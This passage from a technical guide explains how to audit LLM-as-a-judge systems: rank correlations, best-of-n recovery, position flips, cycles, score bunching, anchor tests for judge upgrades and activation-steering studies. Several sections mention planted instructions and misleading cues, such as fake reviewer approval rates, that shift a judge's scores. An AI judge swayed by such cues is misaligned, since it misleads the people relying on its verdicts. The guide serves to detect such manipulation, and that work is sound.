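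One proposed measure correlates the differences between scores for the same sentence, pooled over sentences. Unlike tau, it gives a large difference more weight than a small one. But a single extreme score can distort it, which matters in an audit where a planted instruction may have changed only one item.

The distinction matters most when a program generates several answers to a prompt and uses a judge to pick one (best-of-n selection). In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and the reference scores supplied with the data was 0.47 when pooled across prompts and 0.27 within prompts. The average tau-b was 0.26.

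Landesberg measures the practical value of the selection as

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

where each term is the average reference score of the chosen answers. Recovery was 21%, so most of the possible gain was lost. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, not much better than the 25% expected from choosing one of four at random. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, and agreement about which prompts had good answers overall is no help in choosing among answers to one prompt.

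Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 of the available scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs. On 7,000 pairs, having the judge compare answers directly instead of scoring them reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of those pairs were easy because they included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers and a limited token budget.

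Landesberg also rescaled five judges' scores with a function that never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't fix a judge's misranking of answers. The pooled correlation improved by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

The choice of items affected the pooled correlation even more. Adding one deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised it from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the other four answers. An auditor who fills a test set with obviously good and bad answers will get a high tau from almost any intervention. If the deployed judge has to choose between similar answers, the test set should include some.

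Landesberg's study compares a judge with reference scores, but an auditor can use the same measures to compare a judge's scores from before and after an intervention. The auditor computes tau-b or pairwise accuracy within each question, averages it over the questions, and also reports the share of questions for which the judge's top answer has changed. Resampling whole questions in the bootstrap is even more important here, because resampling individual answers produces duplicates that count as ties.

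*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes accuracy, rho and tau-b within each query in this way. In one test, judges ranked four surveys of the scientific literature by structure for each of 41 topics. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 matched the experts on 42% of pairs. Adding a rubric raised this to 72%, but adding both a rubric and a reference lowered it to 15%. Changing the instructions can therefore change the order substantially. The study counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the experts' judgment exactly, including ties, so the 15% could reflect reversed pairs, false ties or both.

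### The Arena-Hard study of judge settings

Yorke's experiment, used earlier for its noise floor, was mainly meant to compare changes in individual verdicts with changes in the overall score. GPT-4.1 gave verdicts on a five-level scale from −2 (the second model is much better) to 2 (the first is much better). For each prompt, Yorke averaged the verdicts from the two answer orders and recorded a win if the average was positive, a loss if negative and a tie if zero.

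The boundary-change rate is the share of prompts that move between win, tie and loss when the setup changes. The overall score is 50 + 25 times the mean verdict, so it runs from 0 to 100. Yorke measured both on the same prompts:

boundary-change rate = share of prompts where sign(s) ≠ sign(s′)

score change = 25 × mean of (s′ − s)

Here s and s′ are a prompt's average verdicts before and after the change. A direct reversal is the stricter case in which a win becomes a loss or vice versa.

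| Change from the default setup | Score change | Boundary changes | Direct reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 0.5 to 1.2, either way | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy put first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 5.1% |
| Verdict without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | −3.97 | 35.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.18 | 38.3% | 7.9% |

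Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini changed the outcome on more than a third of the prompts, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so the overall score changed less than it did in an ordinary rerun. Yorke ran the two replacement judges only once, in May, so their results are less reliable than the others.

The bare-verdict setup has the highest boundary-change rate in the table, but three quarters of its changes are new ties. GPT-4.1 called a tie on 18.5% of prompts when it reasoned first and on 43.5% when it didn't. Putting accuracy first changed fewer outcomes but reversed more winners. Which is worse depends on what happens to ties. A training program that discards ties would lose many examples under the bare-verdict setup, while the accuracy-first instructions would do more harm to one that relies on the right winner. An auditor should report moves into ties, moves out of ties and direct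 reversals separately.

Some boundary changes are tiny, as when a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other average to 0.5, which counts as a win. These cases explain little of the instability, since the rerun rate fell only from 21.2% to 19.3% when Yorke counted them as ties.

Verdicts on close calls often flip even when nothing has changed. In one unchanged rerun, 43.4% of prompts that had been exact ties in a separate run changed outcome, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest verdicts. A flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many close calls the auditor includes, so flip rates from different sets of items are hard to compare.

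Decisive verdicts can also be wrong. One prompt was a programming problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both answers. One program passed all three examples and the other failed all three, but the default judge recorded a decisive win for the one that failed. A rerun three months later, with nothing changed, reversed the verdict.

### The order of systems on a leaderboard

A leaderboard ranks systems by their average results over many questions, so changes to individual answers can cancel out before they affect a system's place. Landesberg accepts that pooled measures can be adequate for ranking systems. In that case, the auditor should calculate tau from the systems' averages. Ten systems form only 45 pairs, and each pair that changes order lowers tau by about 0.04.

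When systems have similar scores, a rerun can reorder them. Yorke compared GPT-4.1 mini's results with published results for 27 other models. Three unchanged runs put it 11th, 7th and 11th, because several neighbours were within about two points of each other. An intervention that moved it four places would therefore have no larger effect than a rerun. Such a move would barely change tau over all 28 systems, so the auditor should also report the range of places each system takes across reruns.

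The order can also depend on the ranking method. Many leaderboards compare every system with one fixed opponent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models this way, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and found that changing the opponent could change the ranking. The paper then compared every pair of models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength that predicts its chance of beating any other. This raised Kendall's correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 0.82 to 0.86. An auditor who tests an intervention against only one opponent could miss a change in the order that appears with another.

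### Position flips in pairwise verdicts

Pairwise judges can change their verdict when the two answers swap places in the prompt. *Will the Judge Flip?* defines a position flip as a change in which answer the judge prefers after the swap, not which position. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot answers containing advertising, found errors under this swap in an average of 31.4% of verdicts across eight judges, and in 24.4% for the best judge.

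Swapping the order of two answers can change far more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the images were swapped but only 10.5% when it was given the same prompt again. If the baseline run shows answer A first and the altered run shows B first, the auditor may attribute an effect of the order to the intervention. The auditor should therefore use both orders in both conditions and compare the conditions within each order before averaging. The noise floor, measured by rerunning the same prompt, may depend little on the order. In a pilot by Ayyagari, two reruns disagreed on 6.2% of one judge's verdicts in one order and 7.6% in the other, and on 2.9% of another judge's verdicts in each order.

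A position flip doesn't mean that swapping the answers makes the judge less accurate. As *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, a judge that picks A in one order and B in the other must be right exactly once, provided one answer really is better. But an intervention that causes more flips can still lower accuracy. If a share f of pairs flips and the judge is right on a share a of the others, its average accuracy over both orders is

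(1 − f) × a + f/2

With a = 0.9, raising f from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the average from 0.86 to 0.74.

A common remedy is to keep a winner only if the judge picks it in both orders. This discards the unstable pairs without deciding their winners, so the auditor has to report how many pairs remain in each condition. Otherwise, an intervention that makes the judge more sensitive to position could look harmless because the pairs it affected were discarded.

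Position-flip rates also depend on how a study counts unreadable replies. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, counts a pair as a flip if either reply is invalid.

When a judge attaches a probability to each verdict, that probability helps predict which verdicts will flip. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested one such judge, JEV, on 27,367 pairs of political-science texts. JEV changed its choice in 36.6% of the pairs where it had given that choice a probability below 0.5, and in none of the 12,103 where the probability was above 0.95. A flip after an intervention is therefore much stronger evidence of a real change if the judge was confident in its original verdict than if it was uncertain.

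### Cycles

A judge that compares answers two at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking fits these three verdicts. Scores can't produce such a cycle, so a check for cycles applies only to pairwise judges.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure cycles with a coefficient from 1940s statistics. If the judge compares every pair and item i wins sᵢ comparisons, the number of circular triples is

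T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of cyclic triples and T_max is the largest number possible, which is n(n² − 4)/24 for even n and n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n. A value of 1 means there are no cycles. If covering every pair would take too many comparisons, the auditor can compare a random selection of pairs and estimate the rate of cycles from the triples in which all three pairs were compared.

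Eight answers form 56 triples, of which at most 20 can be circular. Suppose a pairwise judge's baseline order puts A last, and a planted instruction then lets A beat the three strongest answers, F, G and H, but not B to E. Since F, G and H each beat B to E, this creates 3 × 4 = 12 circular triples and a coefficient of 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. If the instruction works against every opponent, A moves to first place without creating any circular triples, and the coefficient is 1. The coefficient may therefore reveal a partly successful manipulation, but it can't reveal a fully successful one. Pokharel and colleagues warn that it also can't detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

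They also show that consistency within a run is separate from agreement between runs. A program that shuffled the items at random and answered every comparison by that order would produce no cycles, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next. The researchers had three models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama always had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings had the highest tau between runs. An auditor therefore needs to take both measures before and after the intervention.

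Published rates of cycles vary widely. *JEV versus LLMs* compared every pair of 80 texts and found cycles in 639 of 82,160 triples, or 0.8%, for a coefficient of 0.97. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found cycles in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The rate was highest for three models of similar ability. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

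Cycle rates depend on which triples are counted. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, but it excludes as untestable any triple in which one answer wins both of its comparisons, since such a triple cannot form a cycle. This exclusion raises the rate, so a judge that chose at random could score well above the 25% expected across all triples.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, argue that low overall rates of cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) hide inconsistent judgments on individual documents. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When they judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. This gap is partly expected, because each document has 56 triples and needs only one cycle to be counted. One judge's worst document is stronger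 evidence, since 30% of its triples were cycles. An auditor should examine how cycle rates vary across documents, because an intervention may have disrupted the judge's ordering on only a few of them.

### Measures that combine shift and order

Some measures of agreement respond to both a change of level and a change of order. Weighted kappa compares the average disagreement between the two sets of scores with the disagreement expected if the same scores were paired at random:

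weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

With linear weights, the disagreement is |x − y|. For the uniform rise, the average disagreement is 1 observed and 2.75 expected, so kappa is 0.64. Kappa is also 0.64 when only A rises, because both columns contain the same scores and the same average absolute change. With quadratic weights, (x − y)², large changes count for more, so kappa is 0.913 for the uniform rise and 0.304 when only A rises.

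Lin's concordance coefficient gives the same two values. It is

Lin's coefficient = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²) = r × C_b

where s_xy is the covariance, r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and C_b is a penalty for differences in mean and spread. If the variances are computed by dividing by n, each is 5.25 in these two columns, and C_b = 10.5/11.5 = 0.913 for both. The uniform rise keeps a correlation of 1, so Lin's coefficient is 1 × 0.913 = 0.913. When A alone rises, the correlation falls to 0.333 and the coefficient is 0.333 × 0.913 = 0.304.

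The intraclass correlation comes in two forms that auditors easily confuse. For two sets of scores, with variances now computed by dividing by n − 1, they are

consistency = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y²)

agreement = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)² − s_d²/n)

where s_d² is the variance of the paired differences. The consistency form ignores a change in the mean, so it is 1 for the uniform rise, while the agreement form is 0.92. A report that gives "the intraclass correlation" without naming the form could therefore hide a general rise in scores. The last term in the agreement form subtracts the shift expected by chance. When A alone rises, that term is exactly as large as the squared shift, so both forms equal 0.33.

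| Measure | Uniform rise | One answer raised | Two exchanged | Scores bunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.91 | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.91 | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.16 |
| Intraclass correlation, agreement | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.17 |

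All of these measures need a noise floor, meaning the disagreement between reruns of the same judge. In Yorke's study, reruns of GPT-4.1 agreed with each other at a linearly weighted kappa of only 0.763. The kappa between GPT-4.1 and Gemini was 0.435, and it is fairer to compare that with 0.763 than with the maximum of 1.

Lin's coefficient also depends on how much the items differ in quality. The same uniform rise would give 0.67 if the eight answers had a variance of 1 instead of 5.25. A low value can have several causes. On a longer scale, a uniform rise of 4.9 points would also give 0.304 without changing the ranking, so the auditor should report r and C_b separately.

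## Checking that the judge still separates good answers from bad

In the bunched column of the eight-answer example, the judge's scores are all valid, but seven of the eight are identical. To detect whether a judge has become worse at telling answers apart, the auditor measures how tightly its scores are bunched and checks whether answers known to be good still score higher than answers known to be flawed.

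### Measuring how tightly the scores have bunched

The simplest measure is the share of items with the most common score. This share is 1/8 (12.5%) at baseline and 7/8 (87.5%) when the scores bunch together.

Entropy takes the whole distribution into account. If p(k) is the share of items with score k, then

entropy = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when every item has the same score and highest when the judge uses every score equally often. At baseline, each of eight scores has a share of 1/8, so entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. When the scores bunch into two values with shares of 7/8 and 1/8, entropy falls to 0.54 bits.

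The share of tied pairs rises from 0% to 75%, and the standard deviation (dividing by n) falls from 2.29 to 0.33. However, a judge that used only two scores, giving half the answers a 1 and the other half a 10, would have a standard deviation of 4.5.

The number of distinct scores falls from eight to two. This number is easy to count but often misleading, as Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) found in *The Format is the Filter*, where three judges scored 15,406 answers in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used 33 to 37 different scores, mostly multiples of five. A score that appears twice adds as much to the count as one that appears almost 3,800 times. The count also depends on sample size. With a third of the answers, one judge's count fell from 37 to about 28.

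They recommend the effective number of scores instead:

effective number = 1 / Σ p(k)²

The sum is the chance that two items drawn at random, with replacement, have the same score. The 0–100 scale had an effective number of only 7 to 10 equally used scores, compared with 3 to 4 for a 1–5 scale. In the eight-answer example, the effective number falls from 8 to 1.28.

An auditor should compare these measures only between runs that use the same scale. In Gondara and colleagues' experiment, the format accounted for 97% of the variation in ties and the choice of judge for 0.4%. Part of this is unavoidable, since two randomly drawn pass-or-fail verdicts must match at least half the time. Switching a rubric from scores to pass or fail will therefore increase ties even if the judge assesses answers just as well.

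### Testing the judge on answers of known quality

Bunched scores do not prove that a judge has stopped discriminating, because the answers may really be equally good. To find out, the auditor needs anchor items, a fixed set of items of known quality that the judge scores before and after every change. Separation is the gap between the average scores of the good and flawed anchors, divided by the typical spread within each group:

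separation = (mean of good − mean of flawed) / √((s²_good + s²_flawed)/2)

Cliff's delta makes a similar comparison without dividing by the spread. It is the share of good–flawed pairs in which the good item scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. The table treats A to D as known to be flawed and E to H as known to be good.

| Measure | Baseline | Uniform rise | One answer raised | Two exchanged | Scores bunched |
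|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the commonest score | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Distinct scores | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Entropy (bits) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Tied pairs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Separation | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Cliff's delta | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The first four measures change only when the scores bunch. Separation and Cliff's delta also fall when a flawed answer overtakes good ones, so you can't tell from a low value of either which problem the judge has. Separation is lower for the exchanged answers than for the bunched scores, because bunching shrinks the spread within each group as well as the gap between them. If H also scored 6, separation would be 0/0, which is undefined.

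In pairwise judging, a judge that struggles to tell good answers from bad produces ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested four models on search results and found that the models treated unacceptable passages as equal to the best ones in nearly a third of cases. These ties occurred when a model's preference flipped after the two passages were swapped. With ties excluded, every model was more than 85% accurate, so an auditor who dropped the ties would have missed the problem.

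The same problem affects individual scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared judges' scores with known preferences between two answers. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised the figure to 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were ties. InternLM2.5 20B gave both answers the same score in 69% of pairs.

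*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) explains why a narrow range of scores has this effect. Suppose true quality runs from 1 to 10, but the judge compresses it evenly into whole scores from 6 to 8. Each point on the judge's scale then represents 4.5 points of quality, so two answers that differ by less than that can easily get the same score.

### Replacing a judge with a newer version

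Zhang and Yang tested whether newer judges are harsher, as people who plan upgrades often assume. They replaced Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2, all open-weight models. They ran fixed copies of the weights, so no hosting company could alter a judge during the study.

The judges scored 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences, for which human reviewers had already rated soundness and identified flaws. Of these, 48 served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary proposals. The other 300 formed a pool for checking whether results from the anchors held more widely.

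The researchers preregistered the study in six stages. Before generating any verdicts for a stage, they fixed its prompts, settings and analysis code and recorded a digital fingerprint of them. They also logged 17 later amendments, such as extra replications. These steps make it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

They use the model described earlier, s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b), to sort changes into three classes: a moved origin (b), a changed order (w) and lost resolution (g). They can't observe b, w or g directly, so they infer the class from the pattern of scores.

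| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift on anchors, in standard deviations | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Mean shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation, old → new | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Tied pairs | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Tau between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
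| Tau between two runs, old / new version | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.34 / 0.76 |
| Top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The assumption about harshness fails, since Qwen clearly became more lenient. Gemma's rise in strictness was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Gemma's average score changed little between versions, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest, which widened the gap between weak and strong proposals. Gemma 4's scores also correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A replacement can therefore rank items differently from the old judge and still be better.

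For all three families, tau between versions was lower than tau between two runs of either version. If the versions had differed only in how noisy they were, tau between them should have been roughly between the two rerun values. Turnover in the top 30% was also higher between versions than the average between reruns, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

These excesses imply total turnover of about 38%, 52% and 34%. The figures for Gemma and Mistral don't match the last row of the table. Mistral's would be fragile even if it matched, because with 86% of pairs tied, the tie-breaking rule largely decides which proposals make the top 30%.

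### How Mistral lost its resolution

Mistral 3.2 is the judge mentioned earlier that gave 93% of the pool the same score. The researchers checked whether a software fault could explain this, but all 252 replies they examined parsed correctly and had ordinary lengths. The model also wasn't repeating a stock justification, since pairs of justifications shared, on average, less than 5% of their three-word sequences.

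When prompted separately to list defects without giving a score, Mistral 3.2 listed an average of 8.75 for flawed anchors and 8.0 for clean ones. The older version listed slightly more for the clean ones. Mistral 3.2 could therefore still detect some difference in quality, but its scores barely reflected it.

Changing the temperature made almost no difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the older version's 0.94. The collapse disappeared when the researchers gave the same two versions 48 pieces of code to review. Mistral 3.2 gave its most common score to only 31% of the pieces, and its separation was 1.50, close to the older version's 1.66, so an audit that used only code would have missed the failure on proposals.

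The collapsed judge also looked very stable. Only 2.7% of its top 30% changed on a rerun, the lowest figure among the six judges, because the program broke most ties the same way each time.

### Testing whether the new judge simply knew more

A newer model may score a proposal differently because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. If missing knowledge caused the gap in scores between versions, sharing the facts should have closed it.

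They also prepared placebo packets, which looked similar but had no information about the particular proposal. For a proposal on contextual bandits, a type of decision problem, the placebo contained general statements about reinforcement learning.

| Mean gap between versions, in standard deviations | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Real facts added | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Placebo facts added | 0.15 | 0.15 |

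Real facts reduced the gap slightly, but the placebo reduced it more. The researchers conclude that the packet's format mattered, not its content. Without the placebo, the drop in Qwen's gap from 0.32 to 0.24 could have been mistaken for evidence that knowledge explained part of the gap.

The test doesn't rule out that better information could matter. The researchers had removed evaluative statements from the packets, and the packets covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had identified. In another test, short lists of defects drawn from the reviewers' findings seemed to narrow the gap for Qwen, but a preregistered repetition with Mistral found no such effect.

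Showing the judge a list of defects from the wrong proposal lowered its scores for clean proposals by 0.95 points with the old Qwen and by 0.30 with the new one. A replacement judge can therefore react more or less strongly to misleading text than the old judge did, even if their scores on ordinary items look similar.

### Why recalibration can't restore a changed order

Recalibration uses one version's scores to estimate what the other version would have given. If only the scale's zero point moved, a conversion that never reverses the order of two scores is enough. For the uniform one-point rise in the eight-answer example, the auditor can recover every baseline score exactly by subtracting one point.

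Subtracting the mean rise from every score works badly when only answer A's score has risen. The mean returns to 5.5, but A's score is still seven points too high and the other seven scores are now one point too low. The average error per answer grows from 1 point to 1.75 points.

A change in how the judge weighs its criteria is harder to correct for. Suppose the old judge adds a proposal's marks for soundness and novelty. One proposal has 4 for soundness and 2 for novelty, another has 2 and 4, and both score 6. If the new judge multiplies soundness by 1.5 and novelty by 0.5, the first scores 7 and the second scores 5. No single conversion can turn the old 6 into both 7 and 5, so the judge has to read the proposals again.

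Recalibration also can't restore a judge's lost ability to separate good answers from bad. If the new judge gives every answer a 6, converting that 6 to another score can't show which answers were better.

Zhang and Yang fitted straight-line conversions to 24 anchors and tested them on other proposals. For Qwen, the correction overshot and left a slightly larger gap than before. For Gemma, the gap grew from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. The old Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, which was too little variation to estimate the slope. When they fitted Qwen's conversion to 40 or more proposals drawn at random from the pool, it typically removed 76% to 81% of the mean gap.

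Even conversions fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of the individual gaps by less than 8%. The researchers treat this as evidence that both judges had changed in ways that depend on the proposal. This evidence is convincing for Gemma, whose individual gaps had a reliability of 0.81 under repeated scoring. Qwen's gaps had a reliability of only 0.25, so most of their spread was probably noise, which no conversion could remove.

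### The anchor test

Zhang and Yang propose a test to help operators decide whether to adopt a new version. The test takes about 200 calls to the judge and goes through the questions in the table from top to bottom.

| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has resolution collapsed? | More than half the scores have one value, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't deploy the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | Tau between versions is below the rerun tau of both | Rescore the items or keep the old judge |
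| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of items cross the acceptance mark | Recalibrate on the anchors |

The order of the questions matters because recalibration is pointless if the judge has lost resolution. The first question needs two triggers because separation alone can miss bunched scores. In the bunched column of the eight-answer example, the separation of 0.71 would pass, but 87.5% of the scores have the same value. The exchanged answers have fully spread scores but a separation of 0.19, so the test would indicate a collapse when the fault is a changed order. An auditor should record which trigger fired so that these two faults can be told apart.

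Separation alone was an unreliable warning for Mistral. It was 0.24, just under the threshold of 0.30, and it fell below that threshold in only 51% of resamples of the anchors. The share of answers given the most common score was far past its threshold, so when both triggers were used, 32 anchors were enough to identify the collapse in every resample.

For Qwen and Gemma, samples of 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full set at least 94% of the time. Each sample needs fixed numbers of good and flawed items. Separation could not be calculated for 62% of the eight-anchor samples drawn without this restriction.

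### Two later tests and the limits of the rule

The researchers then tried the thresholds on two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors. Separation remained high, at 3.11, but 12.5% of the anchors crossed the acceptance mark, so the researchers concluded that the judge needed recalibrating. DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than v4-flash and separated the anchors better, but 16.7% of them crossed the mark, so the researchers reached the same conclusion.

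For the GPT pair, the researchers also scored 220 proposals from the pool. The shift was 0.73 standard deviations, larger than expected from the anchors, and 33% of proposals crossed the mark. Recalibration cut this to 19%, but it couldn't improve the choice of the top 30% because it kept the proposals in the same order. The researchers did not repeat this check for DeepSeek.

These trials did not include the question about order. On the pool, tau between the GPT versions was 0.66, while two runs of GPT-5.5 had a tau of 0.82. On the anchors, tau between versions was 0.85, below the rerun values of 0.89 and 0.92. Under the published rule, this change in order would have triggered rescoring, not recalibration. The rule would also have triggered rescoring for Qwen, whose change the researchers treat mainly as a moved origin. If most replacements change the order a little, the test will rarely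 reach its third question. The rule would be more useful if it set a minimum fall in tau.

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds by convention and formalised them after seeing data from the three replacements. Any acceptance-mark threshold between 2% and 12% would have given the same decisions on those three, so the data don't favour 10% over other values in that range. The study also covers few replacements and mainly one type of text. Qwen's shift towards leniency almost disappeared in the code-review test, so an operator should build anchors from the material the judge will score.

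### An earlier audit that measured accuracy

Yang and colleagues, whose debate program appeared earlier, also studied what happens when one judge replaces another. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. On three sets of pairwise comparisons, they used McNemar's test to compare each judge's accuracy with that of the next judge in its series, and corrected for all 18 tests with Holm's method.

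Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters produced significant gains, on two of the three sets. On LLMBar, a set designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it, even without the correction, and accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

This audit and Zhang and Yang's both found that a newer or larger judge is not always better, but they measure different things. If 50 verdicts improve and 50 get worse, McNemar's test detects no change in accuracy, although 100 verdicts have changed. The MiniMax results therefore don't show that the releases are interchangeable. Zhang and Yang's scores reveal ties and shifts that an accuracy figure can miss, but their main results come from one kind of document, whereas Yang and colleagues used several data sets.

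Yang and colleagues also took a majority vote over repeated calls to the same judge. Five votes raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. More calls are therefore unlikely to restore a judge's lost ability to separate good answers from bad.

### Anchors with human scores

An auditor needs an outside standard to find out which of two versions of a judge is closer to the truth, because comparing them only shows how they differ. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used human marks for 977 Brazilian school essays, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five changes of model each moved the average score by 19 to 133 points. Two made the judge more lenient and three made it stricter, which is further evidence against the assumption that newer judges are harsher.

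Using 100 human-marked essays to correct each judge's average reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges and people disagreed about individual essays, though some of that disagreement could reflect mistakes in the human marks. With a pass mark of 600, and counting the human marks as right, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

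Sunkavalli also tested how many anchor essays must be rescored to detect a change of version. Rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but reliably detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

Human-marked anchors can also show whether a fall in scores comes from the judge or from the system it is judging. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of these anchors. A decline in the system can't affect these scores, so any lasting change must come from the judge. The paper tests this method in simulations with a real change of judge version, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one data set and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

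Li's method tracks only the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. That gap would stay the same if a good anchor and a flawed one swapped scores, or if all the scores moved to their old average. The auditor can detect both changes from the same replies by also calculating the separation between the scores of good and flawed anchors, and the share of replies that give the most common score.

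## A worked reading of three measures in an activation-steering study

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues report W1, Spearman's rho and the validity rate for the same interventions, so their results show what an auditor can learn by reading the three together. They first estimated how a judge's activations change when an answer carries a misleading cue. They then used activation steering to make a similar change artificially while the judge read answers without the cue, to see whether the scores would move as if the cue were there. They also used it to reverse the change for answers with the cue, to see whether the scores would recover.

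### What the cues did to seven judges

Before steering anything, the researchers measured the effect of the cues. They took 500 questions from each of nine public benchmarks, had a model answer each question once, and altered every answer with seven types of cue. Each type had a favourable and an unfavourable version. For example, one favourable note said that 96% of earlier reviewers had rated the answer highly, and the unfavourable version said 19%. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10 under strict instructions.

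| Judge | Baseline mean | Favourable cues: mean shift | Favourable cues: W1 | Unfavourable cues: mean shift | Unfavourable cues: W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.71 | +0.243 | 0.243 | −0.853 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.53 | +0.175 | 0.185 | −0.935 | 0.945 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.61 | +0.152 | 0.162 | −0.870 | 0.880 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.48 | +0.098 | 0.108 | −0.685 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.39 | +0.082 | 0.092 | −0.610 | 0.620 |
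| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.42 | +0.065 | 0.075 | −0.545 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.27 | +0.020 | 0.060 | −0.360 | 0.370 |

Every judge lowered its scores for unfavourable cues far more than it raised them for favourable ones. People who compared original and altered answers for six of the seven cue types saw almost no difference in quality. Their average ratings passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30 on a five-point scale, so a drop in answer quality doesn't explain the lower scores.

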